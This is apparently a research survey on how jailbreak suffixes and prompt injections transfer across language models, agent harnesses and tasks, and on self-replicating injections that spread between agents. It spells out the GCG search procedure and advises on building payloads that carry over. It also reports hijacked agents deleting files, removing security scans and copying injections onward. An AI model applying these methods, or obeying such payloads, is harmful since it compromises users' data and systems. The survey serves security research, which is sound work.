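Researchers first studied transfer in image classifiers, programs that identify what a picture shows. Tiny changes to a picture's pixels could make one classifier mislabel it, and the altered picture often fooled others too. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) reviews several explanations. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that different classifiers learn to rely on the same fragile features of their data. Demontis and colleagues pointed to the complexity of the models and the similarity of their gradients, which measure how a model's error responds to small changes in the input.

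Text is harder to attack this way, because an attacker has to swap whole tokens and can't adjust them slightly. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the white-box search GCG. It looks for a suffix, a short string that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request. In outline, it works like this:

1. Add a string of 20 placeholder tokens to the request, and choose an opening phrase that would show the model agreeing to it.
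2. For each position in the string, use the model's gradients to list the 256 most promising replacement tokens.
3. Try 512 random single-token swaps from these lists, and measure how likely each one makes the agreeing phrase.
4. Keep the best swap and repeat, up to 500 times.

The search targets only the opening phrase because a model that starts by agreeing usually goes on to comply. Zou and colleagues wanted universal suffixes, meaning ones that work for many requests, so they optimized each suffix on 25 requests at once. They also optimized each one on several open models to help it transfer to others.

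The researchers tested the suffixes on 388 requests. The better of two suffixes built on two sizes of Vicuna, an open model, got harmful answers about 34% of the time from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 32% of the time from Google's PaLM-2, but never from Claude 2. Without a suffix, GPT-4 complied 8% of the time. The paper also reports higher figures, such as 87% for GPT-3.5, but these count a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, so they overstate how well a worm carrying only one suffix would do.

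A longer search sometimes made transfer worse. In a run on four open models, success on the commercial models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, probably because the later swaps exploited quirks of those four models.

### The dispute over universality

*On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) soon raised doubts about transfer, reporting that suffixes built on the smaller Vicuna were much less successful on other models. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, then repeated the search with source models that Zou and colleagues had used, and tested the suffixes on 13 open models. After subtracting the harmful answers that each model gave without a suffix, they found that transfer was inconsistent and that the average gain was zero on three of the models. Suffixes didn't transfer reliably even between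 the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

The most resistant models had all gone through preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers. Models trained only on examples of good answers were much easier to attack, even if they refused plain harmful requests.

The two sets of results are compatible. Meade and colleagues also got suffixes to transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little transfer to GPT-4. They accept that some suffixes may transfer to well-defended models, and deny only that GCG finds them reliably. That unreliability offers limited protection, since an attacker needs only one such suffix and can test candidates on several models before using one.

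Some of the failures also had nothing to do with transfer, because two of the three suffixes built on both Llama 2 models together got no harmful answers even from those models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) avoids this problem by counting only cases in which the attack had worked on its source model. In its tests, GCG injections built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, succeeded about 25–36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at up to 7.7%. Transfer between model families is therefore rare for this kind of attack, even when the payload works well on its source model.

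*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (Biswas, Nishino and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a different search. Suffixes built on Llama 2 succeeded 21% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 47% of the time on Mistral 7B, but had limited success on GPT-4o mini and Claude. Mistral was the easiest model to attack directly, so the 47% may be due more to Mistral's weakness than to good transfer, as with model C in the table.

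### Attacks on text and attacks on internal representations

An email reaches every model as the same text, but each model turns it into its own internal representation, a long list of numbers. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on the input can transfer between models, but attacks on the representation can transfer only if the two models' representations line up. Similarly, two spreadsheets can compute the same total from the same inputs but keep their intermediate steps in different cells. A false input makes both totals wrong, but overwriting cell D7 in both may make only one wrong.

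Gupta and colleagues prove, for a simple case, that an attack on the input can transfer between two networks even when an attack on their internal representations does not. The first network computes a representation φ(x) of an input x and uses weights w to produce the output w·φ(x). The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and an attack that changes x has the same effect on both. But an attack that adds δ to the representation changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ, which is usually different.

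If Q is a random rotation, the attack is equally likely to push the second network's output toward or away from what the attacker wants. The effect also shrinks as the representation gets longer. For a representation of 4,096 numbers, the average size of the effect is about 1% of the original.

The team's experiments mostly agree with the theory. The team trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Altered pictures that fooled one classifier fooled the others at similar or slightly lower rates, while changes to the internal layers rarely transferred. For language models, the team optimized "soft prompts", which are strings of 80 embeddings fed directly into the model that don't have to match real tokens. Many of these broke the model they were optimized on but rarely made other models more harmful.

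Soft prompts transferred between 13 closely related versions of one Llama 3 model, most of them made by fine-tuning it on different data. The versions' representations pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity between independently developed models was below 0.05.

The theory also explains why two earlier teams failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models that read both images and text, although text jailbreaks could transfer. Many of these models use an adapter to convert each image into numbers for the language model, and each adapter does this differently. An image therefore acts more like a change to the representation than a change to the input. When Gupta and colleagues attacked 16 such models with text instead, a suffix built on two of them could succeed up to 100% of the time on some of the others but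 never on the rest.

The theory explains why text attacks can transfer but not why so many don't. The proof assumes that the two networks give the same output for every possible input. Real models respond similarly to ordinary language because developers train them on similar text for similar jobs, but little in that training would make them respond similarly to a meaningless string. If that is right, fluent payloads should transfer better than gibberish. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and that the strength of their soft prompts varied a lot from run to run.

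The barrier between representations also does little to protect an agent's user, because an attacker who writes an email is already attacking the input.

### Properties that predict transfer

Ball and colleagues looked for measurable properties of a suffix that predict where it will work. They used the refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Adding this difference to the model's activity makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes it refuse less often. The team built 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models and tested them on new requests.

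How far a suffix pushed the model's activity away from refusal was the best predictor of transfer in three of the four models. Changes in other directions mattered less. Suffixes did not transfer much better between requests with similar meanings. Altering GCG to favor a stronger push raised its success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1%. This supports a causal link, but the gain is small.

Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on a single model. So does *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025), which found that the most universal suffixes dominate the information reaching the last few tokens before a model answers. Ball and colleagues compared only one pair of models. Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked better on Qwen 2.5, the easier model to attack, than suffixes built on Qwen did on Llama. The push away from refusal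 again predicted success on Qwen, but too few suffixes worked on Llama to show a pattern.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested far more models, running 10,329 jailbreak prompts ten times each on 20 open models from three families. They measured a jailbreak's strength on a model by the average harmfulness of the ten answers. They measured the similarity of two models by how often both represented the same prompts as close neighbors, using 10,000 harmless prompts. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. An attacker should therefore prefer a payload that works every time on the source model over one that worked once.

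No pair of very similar models showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so a defender can't rely on an unusual model for protection.

### Shared training data

Two models can become similar by learning from the same data. Zou and colleagues suspected this in 2023 because suffixes built on Vicuna, which had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, worked much better on OpenAI's models than on Claude. However, Google's PaLM-2 was almost as vulnerable as OpenAI's models, which fits this explanation less well.

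In three pairs of models from different families, Angell and colleagues trained the source model to imitate the target's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. The models became more similar, and jailbreaks built on the source worked better on the target. An attacker could therefore try the same thing against a commercial model by collecting its answers to ordinary questions, which its safety filters aren't designed to block, though the developer might notice the volume of requests.

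The clearest evidence that shared training data helps an attack transfer comes from an attack that tries to tie up a provider's servers by making its model write endlessly. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) built prompts for a small Llama model fine-tuned on answers from DeepSeek's R1. The prompts often drew more than 4,096 tokens from other models trained on the same answers, including some based on Qwen. Output from four other Llama models stayed below 800 tokens, as did most answers from four unrelated models, so shared fine-tuning data mattered more than belonging to the same model family. But models trained on R1's answers tend to write at length anyway, so the attack may have had little to do with some of the long outputs.

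A payload does not always transfer between models from the same developer, as the two Llama 2 models showed. Meade and colleagues also found that models trained to imitate safer ones learned to refuse harmful requests but remained easy to attack. A payload built on such an imitation may be too weak to work on the original.

### Meaningless strings and persuasive language

GCG suffixes look like random characters, whereas people usually write injections in ordinary sentences. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on tasks such as getting a model to reveal a secret key or give a false answer. The paper's method starts with fluent prompts assembled from attacks in an online game, then swaps one word at a time, guided by how the source model's internal activity changes.

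The table shows the payloads' success rates on the source model (Qwen2.5 7B) and two others. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so ordinary sentences score low.

| Payload | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o mini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG strings | 58.7% | 5.6% | 0.7% | 17,464 |
| Fluent prompts before optimization | 58.0% | 37.0% | 23.2% | 81 |
| Fluent prompts after optimization | 71.6% | 44.4% | 23.2% | 128 |
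| Prompts by human experts | 73.4% | 19.2% | 0% | 99 |

The GCG strings succeeded 58.7% of the time on Qwen2.5 and 5.6% on Llama 3, while the optimized fluent prompts succeeded 71.6% and 44.4% of the time. If both models faced the same payloads, these figures limit the possible transfer rate, which is the share of payloads successful on Qwen2.5 that also worked on Llama 3. For the GCG strings, the transfer rate was at most 5.6/58.7, or about 9.5%, which assumes that every string that worked on Llama 3 also worked on Qwen2.5. For the optimized fluent prompts, the two success rates add up to 116%, so at least 16% of the prompts must have worked on both models, and the transfer rate was at least 16/71.6, or about 22%.

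Most of the advantage over GCG came from the fluent starting text rather than from optimization. The fluent prompts did as well on GPT-4o mini before optimization as after it, and they kept a similar share of their success on Llama 3.

Fluent prompts don't always transfer. The experts' prompts were also fluent, but none worked on GPT-4o mini. The researchers suggest that commercial developers had specifically trained their models against common attacks. All of these models are small and old by late-2026 standards, so the contrast between payloads is more informative than the rates themselves.

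Fluent jailbreaks also transfer much better in some directions than in others. In *VERA*, Lochab, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write them. Of the prompts that broke Llama 2 7B, 41.9% also worked on Google's Gemini Pro, while none of the prompts that broke Gemini Pro worked on Llama 2 7B. A prompt that breaks a resistant model will often work on a weaker one, as Ball and colleagues saw with Llama 3.2 and Qwen. An attacker who can run the longer search may therefore do best to develop prompts against the most resistant model available.

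However, the evidence for this is thin. VERA succeeded against Llama 2 7B on only 10.8% of 400 requests, so the 41.9% figure appears to be based on about 43 prompts. Those prompts may also have been for the mildest requests, which other models would have answered more readily anyway.

Fluent text is harder to filter out. A filter that blocks high-perplexity text cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 65.5% to 21.5%, but VERA's only from 70% to 58.9%. But a developer can read a fluent attack, recognize the trick and train new models against it.

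A worm written in ordinary language is also more likely to keep working as agents copy it, because a persuasive paragraph can still persuade with a word or two missing. Meade and colleagues cite research showing that changing a few characters disables many optimized attacks, so an agent could break a meaningless string by copying it slightly wrong.

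## How well payloads carry over between working agents

An attack can fail even when the model follows the payload's instructions, because the agent may lack the tools or access they require. The hidden paragraph in the office example contained instructions to search files and then send an email with an attachment. Another firm's assistant might run on the same model but have no file search, or the firm might keep its payroll in a system that needs a separate login. The model would then try to follow the attacker's instructions and get an error message.

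For a payload to work on a second agent, the agent has to load the text, its model has to follow it, and its harness has to allow the resulting actions. If each condition holds independently half the time at a new firm, the payload works there one time in eight. Most transfer tests give every model the text and the same tools, so their success rates are higher than an attacker should expect against agents at unfamiliar firms.

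### What has to match besides the model

Where hostile text appears can matter more than its wording. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, planted text in copies of six popular websites to try to make web agents click through to an attacker's site. On the copy of LinkedIn, they asked three open models to check the About section of someone's profile. Text planted in that section succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 1% for text planted in a random post in the main feed. In a controlled test on the email site, otherwise identical attacks succeeded 46% to 66% of the time with a button, depending on the model, but only 6% to 9% with a link.

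A payload also works better if it fits what the user asked for. Korgul and colleagues rewrote up to a fifth of each injection to refer to the user's task, for instance by promising "the meeting details" instead of "the content". The average success rate rose from 3.3% to 18.6% on a calendar task and from 6.7% to 16.7% on a food delivery task. They tested only the two most vulnerable tasks, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. An attacker can guess at the user's task because many people ask their agents for much the same things. For example, an email assistant will probably be asked to summarize the inbox at some point.

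An attacker who can't guess the task can optimize a payload on several tasks at once. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, payloads built this way still worked on tasks and domains not used in the optimization. But reusing an attack across tasks may make it easier to notice, because a user whose request fails is more likely to look at what the agent did. *Learning to Inject* (2026) transferred attacks from GPT-5 nano to five other models. Attacks with a fixed goal left the user's own task mostly intact, while attacks reused across entirely new tasks disrupted it more.

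Many agents search a collection and load only the best matches, as Copilot did in the EchoLeak attack, and the search often relies on a separate embedding model. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) describes short fragments of text that push a hostile document into the top five results. With OpenAI's embeddings, a fragment at the start of the document worked about 80% of the time, but almost never after the researchers moved it further into the text. Most other embedding models were less sensitive to position. A payload can therefore fail at a new firm because the search never passes it to the agent's main model.

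Some payloads also imitate the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, and these markers differ between models. In *ChatInject* (2025), the attack success rate on the open model Qwen-3 was over 20% higher when the payload imitated Kimi K2's format, the most similar to Qwen-3's, than when it imitated Grok 2's, the least similar.

### The same model in a different harness

*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) provides the best evidence on the harness, from an experiment that varied nothing else. Bagmar and Saraf altered the documentation of software projects, then asked coding agents to set the projects up. The altered files told the agent to install a package from the wrong server, under a slightly wrong name, or in a version with known security holes, but contained no malicious code themselves.

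In one scenario, the documentation pointed to an untrusted package server on the local machine. The agent caught the problem in 10 of 10 runs in one harness, but in only 9 of 30 in another harness with the same model and project. When the server was an external website instead, the agent caught it in none of 10 runs in the first harness and all 10 in the second. These differences are too large to be chance. Neither harness was safer in both cases, so an attacker can't assume that the harness that was weaker against one payload will be weaker against the next.

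*QueryIPI* (2025) reports a similar case, in which the attack is hidden in the description of a tool that an agent loads along with its other tools. The researchers tried one such description on simulated versions of five coding agents, each running on GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in turn. It succeeded 26% of the time on average, but 95% of the time on Cline with GPT-5. On Copilot, success fell from 85% to almost nothing when they switched the model. *QueryIPI* attributes this drop to the way Copilot joins all its tool descriptions into a single line. If that is right, one model could pick out the hostile instruction from that line and the others couldn't, and testing the models or the harness separately would not have revealed this.

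Harness effects aren't always this clear. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three harnesses and found overall attack success rates of 40.0% in OpenClaw, 45.8% in NemoClaw and 48.6% in Nanobot. Poisoned skill files worked better than emails in OpenClaw, while emails worked better in Nanobot. They conclude that safety depends on the model and harness together. However, the percentages suggest only 24 cases per attack type for Nanobot and NemoClaw, against 40 for OpenClaw, so the differences could easily be chance. Bagmar and Saraf's result supports the same conclusion much more strongly.

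### Transfer between models in the contests

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their 2025 contest on the 13 contest models and two others. Each attack kept its original scenario, with the same user request, tools and insertion point for the attack text, so only the model changed. The table shows how attacks that had succeeded against one model performed on others.

| Model the attacks had broken | Number of attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
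|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that had broken the most robust model worked on other developers' models about as often as attacks usually work when repeated on the model they were made for. Attacks that had broken a weak model almost never worked on the strongest ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack can get past strong safety training only by exploiting a more basic flaw in how models follow instructions, and that weaker models share this flaw.

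That explanation is plausible, but the top row has only 44 attacks, so each of its percentages could be off by about 15 points. Those attacks also come from the minority of scenarios in which anyone broke Opus. These may have been the easiest scenarios, where almost any decent attack would work on almost any model.

Contestants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model to another, which would make transfer look better than it is. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the contest, so nobody could have adapted an attack to it. The full set of attacks succeeded 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. So a good number of payloads carry over to a model their makers never targeted, though far fewer than the Gemini 2.5 Pro figure would suggest.

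Gray Swan's earlier contest, in spring 2025, was much larger, with almost 2,000 participants, 1.8 million attempts and 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports the same pattern, in which attacks that worked on robust models carried over to weaker ones. It also found that models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The paper warned of "correlated failures" across systems. One attack template, with only the harmful request changed, worked for 58% of the tested behaviors on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B. These figures cover attacks by users as well as indirect injections.

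### Why transfer looks one-sided

Korgul and colleagues ran the same 630 combinations of task and injection on six models. GPT-5 was the most robust, and on average 82.5% of the injections that hijacked it also hijacked another model. For DeepSeek-R1, the least robust, the average was 39.1%.

Much of this gap comes from the difference in how often the two models fail. Of the injections, 80 worked on GPT-5, 273 worked on DeepSeek-R1, and about 71 worked on both. Those 71 are 89% of GPT-5's failures but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. Any two models with such different failure rates would show a gap, even if their weaknesses were unrelated.

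If GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 had failed independently, about 35 injections (80 × 273/630) would have worked on both. The actual number was twice that, so the models' weaknesses are related, and the great majority of injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on DeepSeek-R1. But 77 of the 80 successful injections on GPT-5 used a button, so part of what the models share may be a tendency to click buttons that has little to do with the persuasive text around them.

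Either way, an attacker who can run the longer search does best to build a payload against the most robust model, as with the jailbreaks in the previous section.

### Attacks that look like part of the job

Small open models are much cheaper to practice on, but the evidence is mixed on whether attacks developed on them work on leading commercial models. As the previous section described, injections built with GCG on a small Qwen model almost never worked on GPT-5. *SEAL* (2026) reports better results for a kind of tool poisoning, in which the attacker plants hostile text in a tool that the agent uses. Triggers optimized on a Qwen or a Llama model remained effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. Triggers that relied on structural patterns in the text carried over better than those that relied on contradictions, perhaps because models differ more in how they react to inconsistencies. Triggers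 also carried over better from Qwen to the more vulnerable Llama models than from Llama to Qwen.

Poisoned skills seem to carry over for a related reason. In *SkillJect* (2026), the skill's instructions present a harmful helper script as a routine step that must come first. Skills built against one model partly worked on others without changes, which the researchers attribute more to this structure than to the wording. The attack in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) leaves a file in the agent's workspace that later steps depend on. The paper reports tests between GPT-5.5 and MiniMax-M3, among others, and argues that the attack works regardless of how a model was trained, though a handful of models is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

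Bagmar and Saraf's results fit this explanation well. Agents usually noticed an obviously misspelled package name, but nearly all of the nine combinations of harness and model failed to question an untrusted server. Bagmar and Saraf found the same failure when they repeated the tests with JavaScript and Rust packages. The user has asked the agent to install what the documentation lists, so the attack doesn't have to persuade the model of anything. Relying on differences between models is therefore a poor defense against such attacks, but they are also easier to stop with ordinary software. A fixed check of each package's name, source and version before installation prevented most of the failures.

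A payload that reaches a second agent can still fail there, depending on the attacker's goal. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did each in at least 60% of cases. Both often leaked other data, Sonnet in 65% of cases and GPT-5.1 in 93%. An attacker might therefore be able to reuse a GPT-5.1 payload on Sonnet to steal a confidential document, but would need a different payload, if one exists, to steal a password.

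### The vending machine

GPT-Red's attack on the vending machine in OpenAI's office involved a different kind of transfer, from a practice version of an agent to the real one. Andon Labs built the real agent, Vendy, which talks with customers in Slack, tracks stock, changes prices, and orders products based on its budget and customer demand.

OpenAI gave GPT-Red a written description of Vendy and a simulation that closely mirrored the live deployment. GPT-Red sent attacks to the simulated agent, watched which tools it called, and revised its messages. It then attacked the live agent and achieved the three goals described earlier. According to OpenAI's paper, the successful attack used fake metadata to make its message appear to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the flaws and was testing new safeguards in July 2026.

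This shows that an attacker can develop a payload away from the target and then use it on a live system with real stock and customers. It doesn't prove that payloads transfer between models, because OpenAI doesn't say which models ran the simulated and live agents, and a simulation made to mirror the real agent closely would normally use the same model. The tools, the rules for customers and the place where messages arrive also matched, so little that could have broken the payload changed.

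There was also only one target, and the same false claim to be an administrator could achieve all three goals, so they aren't independent tests. OpenAI doesn't report how many messages GPT-Red sent to the live agent.

In the same paper, OpenAI tested transfer between models directly, and the results were less favorable to the attacker. It trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine models, then tried the attacks found for each one on the other eight. They didn't always work, because OpenAI had trained GPT-Red to look for each model's particular weaknesses. A criminal with the same tool could instead reward it for attacks that work on all nine, but nobody has published results on how well that would work.

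### When many organizations run the same agent

Most attackers won't get a simulation from the target's owner, but they may not need one. Firms tend to rent a model from one of a few developers and run it in a popular harness, often with the default settings. OpenClaw gained millions of users within weeks of going viral in January 2026, and an attacker can install it too. A payload that works on the attacker's own copy has already worked against most of what it will meet on other people's copies, except for their private data and any extra tools or restrictions.

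Suppose an attacker emails 100,000 agents with a payload that succeeds 10% of the time on the model it was built for. If every agent runs that model, the attacker compromises 10,000. If only 40% run it and the payload never works on the others, the total is 4,000. If the payload succeeds 5% of the time on the other 60%, the total is 7,000. Sending the emails costs the same in each case.

If a payload doesn't transfer, the attacker can still build a separate one for each of the other models, so the effort grows with the number of models. If a working payload costs $20 to find, as in the earlier example, payloads for ten models cost $200, which would deter few attackers. But if each one takes weeks of expert work, the attacker may target only the most popular model.

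Using different models does protect against everyone failing at once. Suppose a new payload has a 10% chance of working on any given model, and an attacker tries it on ten companies. If all ten use the same model, there is a 10% chance that all of them are compromised and a 90% chance that none are. If they use ten models with unrelated weaknesses, one company is still compromised on average, but the chance that five or more are is about 1 in 600.

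However, the chance that at least one company is compromised rises from 10% to 65%, which helps an attacker who needs only one way in. The same calculation applies within a company whose agents run different models. If those agents share files or passwords, the attacker can target the weakest one. The contests showed that real models have related weaknesses, so variety prevents fewer mass failures than this example suggests.

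An individual firm gains more from choosing a robust model than from choosing an unusual one. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran succeeded 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, even though Qwen3 VL is not among the most common models in Western offices.

Sharing a model also helps defenders, because one update can protect every customer. An early version of GPT-Red found that text imitating a model's own reasoning could take over GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time in attacks by a user. After OpenAI trained against this type of attack, the rate on GPT-5.6 Sol was below 10%. A payload that works on many victims can therefore stop working on most of them after one release, although firms that stay on an older model remain exposed.

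### How far one payload can go

Good evidence shows that one payload can work on many victims when they run the same kind of agent for the same kind of work. The best evidence comes from outside the laboratory, where Tenet's planted bug reports got coding agents at more than 100 companies to run its test program. These companies had never coordinated their security, but their agents read error reports from the same service and had similar tools for acting on them.

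Some payloads carry over between agents that run on different models. "Friendly Fire" took over both Claude Code and Codex with one altered library, whereas the attacks in "Comment and Control" needed separate text for each of three coding agents. The contests show that the best attacks can carry over to other developers' models, but most of the successful attacks are not among the best, and an attacker can't be certain which ones will carry over without trying them.

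The evidence is weakest for the claim that a single fixed text can work across different models, harnesses and tasks at once. The closest example in Dziemian and colleagues' contest was a group of 63 nearly identical attacks in which one contestant told the agent it was inside a simulation. Together, these attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. But the contestant changed a sentence or a few words to fit each scenario, and could see the whole conversation while doing so. The most successful strategies also differed between agents that wrote code, used ordinary tools or controlled a computer screen. Only one strategy ranked in the top three for more than one of these types of agent.

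Having to change a few words is a small obstacle for an attacker who can use a language model to do it. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker that wrote working injections even for models it was not trained against, so a criminal may not need to know which model a company uses. A payload that spreads by itself can't be adapted this way unless the agents that pass it on rewrite it.

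## Injected instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent

A self-replicating injection spreads in a cycle of four steps:

1. A payload enters an agent's context, for example in an email.
2. The agent follows it and carries out the attacker's task.
3. The agent puts a copy of the payload in an outgoing message, a shared file or some other place that agents read.
4. Another agent's harness loads the copy, and the cycle starts again.

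An ordinary injection needs only the first two steps. A self-replicating injection also differs from the prototype in Mogensen (2026), *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, which is malware that uses a model to break into computers.

Researchers have tested several ways to copy injected instructions from one agent to another. The methods differ mainly in how much the model has to do and how exact the copy has to be.

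### Copies that travel through memory

The 2024 worm Morris II relied on the memory of email assistants. Cohen and colleagues' test assistant saved incoming mail in a database and loaded the most relevant stored emails before drafting a message. A poisoned email could therefore sit in the database until the user wrote about a related subject. The model then included the payload in its draft, and the worm spread to the recipient's assistant when that assistant saved the email in its own database.

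Cohen and colleagues tested the worm, Morris II, on Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA, an open model that reads both images and text. PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on language models, lists it as an exercise. All three models are now obsolete, so the rates from 2024 are weak evidence about current assistants. The design flaw is still relevant because a payload gets many chances to work when an assistant stores strangers' emails and loads them into later drafts.

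Gu and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger simulation in *Agent Smith*, with up to one million agents. The agents all used LLaVA-1.5, had albums of images and chatted in random pairs. In every round, one agent in each pair picked an image from its album, asked a question about it and sent both to its partner, which saved the image. The researchers optimized an altered image so that agents would tend to pick it and would give harmful answers after seeing it, then put it into one agent's album. It infected almost all of the million agents in about 30 rounds.

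The harness passed on the image file in this experiment, so every copy was perfect and no model had to reproduce the attack. For this reason, Lee and Tiwari don't count Agent Smith as self-replicating, although the effect on the population is the same. The bigger limitation is that all the agents ran the same model. The earlier work on internal representations found that image attacks rarely transfer between models, so the infection would probably have stalled in a mixed population.

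### Agents that repeat the payload

Lee and Tiwari's 2024 attack, Prompt Infection, instructs each agent to repeat the payload in full so that models don't rephrase it. The payload contains text that makes the agent drop its original job, tasks for agents with particular roles, a space for stolen data, and the instruction to repeat everything. The last agent in the chain skips the repetition, so the user sees only the attacker's message, such as a link to malware.

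They tested it on a chain of agents. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page, and the others (a strategist, a summarizer, an editor and a writer) refined its output. They wrote 120 user requests and combined them with three goals (a scam, false content and a malware link). For comparison, they used a payload that made the first agent pass on an instruction without the order to repeat it.

When every agent could see the full message history, repetition made the attack about 14% more successful on GPT-4o and 209% more successful on GPT-3.5 Turbo. When agents saw only part of the history, the self-replicating attack did about 20% worse, because a single agent that failed to repeat the payload stopped it from spreading further.

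GPT-3.5 was infected less often than GPT-4o, but not because it recognized attacks better. Lee and Tiwari write that GPT-4o ignored 66% of the self-replicating attacks and GPT-3.5 only 9%. These figures come from a breakdown of failed attacks, so they are probably shares of the failures, not of all attempts. If so, attacks on GPT-4o failed mostly because it ignored them, while attacks on GPT-3.5 failed mostly because it garbled the copy, did nothing or made some other error. Current models make far fewer such errors, so they lack the accidental protection that weak models had.

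#### The simulated town

Lee and Tiwari also built towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, with four exchanges per conversation. They infected the first agent by replacing its system instructions, which gave the attack a stronger start than an outsider would normally get. It took 4.7 turns on average to infect all 10 agents in the smallest town and about 10.7 to infect all 50 in the largest, a little over twice as long for five times as many agents.

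This is close to what we would expect from pairing alone. An infected agent meets one other agent per turn, so the number of infected agents can at most double each turn. Even if every meeting passed on the infection, it would take four turns to reach 10 agents and six to reach 50. It takes longer in practice because infected agents increasingly meet each other.

Whether the infection spread depended on how the harness chose memories. Each agent loaded only three at a time, and the harness picked the most recent, relevant and important ones, using a model to rate importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the payload an average of 1.94, so other memories displaced it and the infection died out after three turns. The researchers then added one line addressed to the rating model, which raised the average to 10, and the infection spread through the whole town. An attacker who had tested only whether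 agents obeyed the payload would have missed this obstacle.

### Copies in instruction files and skills

In the *ClawWorm* attack (Zhang et al., 2026), a single message gets an OpenClaw agent to change its core configuration so that the payload comes back at every restart. The agent then passes the payload to other agents it encounters.

The copy in the configuration keeps the first agent infectious, but it doesn't infect other agents by itself unless they load the same file. An agent that loses the payload at the end of a session might contact three other agents while infected, whereas one that reloads it every morning may eventually contact every agent it works with.

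A project's AGENTS.md file serves both functions, because every coding agent that opens the project loads it. If an infected agent can edit that file and save the change to the shared repository, the next developer's agent loads the payload from a file meant for legitimate instructions. An infected agent might also add the payload to an installed skill that its team shares. The harness would then distribute the file, so the copy would be exact. The trojanized skills on ClawdHub didn't spread this way, because users had to install each one.

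### OpenAI's finding of September 2026

The 2024 experiments used payloads that people had designed to replicate. OpenAI's September post, *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*, disclosed payloads written by an automated attacker that OpenAI had asked to look for them. According to CBINEWS, OpenAI added one requirement to the attacker's usual goals, that the injection must get the model to repeat the injection on a public output channel. The attacker searched in simulated tasks, many involving email, calendars and similar connected services. Cross dates the finding to June 27, when OpenAI was training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks.

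The simplest example is an email from a personal trainer's assistant. The user asks an agent to reply and book a session. Hidden text in the email tells the agent to reply in a particular language and, with a plausible office reason, to quote the whole email. The agent does both, so its reply contains the injection. The request looks harmless because people often quote emails.

This example shows copying more clearly than spread, because the agent's reply goes back to the mailbox that sent the payload and reaches nobody new unless other people are on the thread. To spread further, the agent would also have to include the payload in messages to other contacts.

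The other examples did more damage:

- A user asked for a spreadsheet based on a set of data. The data contained a fake system warning, which led the agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file.
- A fake note, made to look like the saved state of an earlier session, led an agent to remove a security scan from a software build script.
- In Slack, a series of messages that seemed relevant to the task gradually drew the agent away from it. The agent ended up sending messages for the attacker and reposting the injection.

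OpenAI describes the Slack attack as multi-hop, meaning that one agent read several messages, not that the injection passed between agents. Cross notes that only one agent reproduces the injection in all the published examples. Nobody has shown from this work that a second agent would load that copy and reproduce it again.

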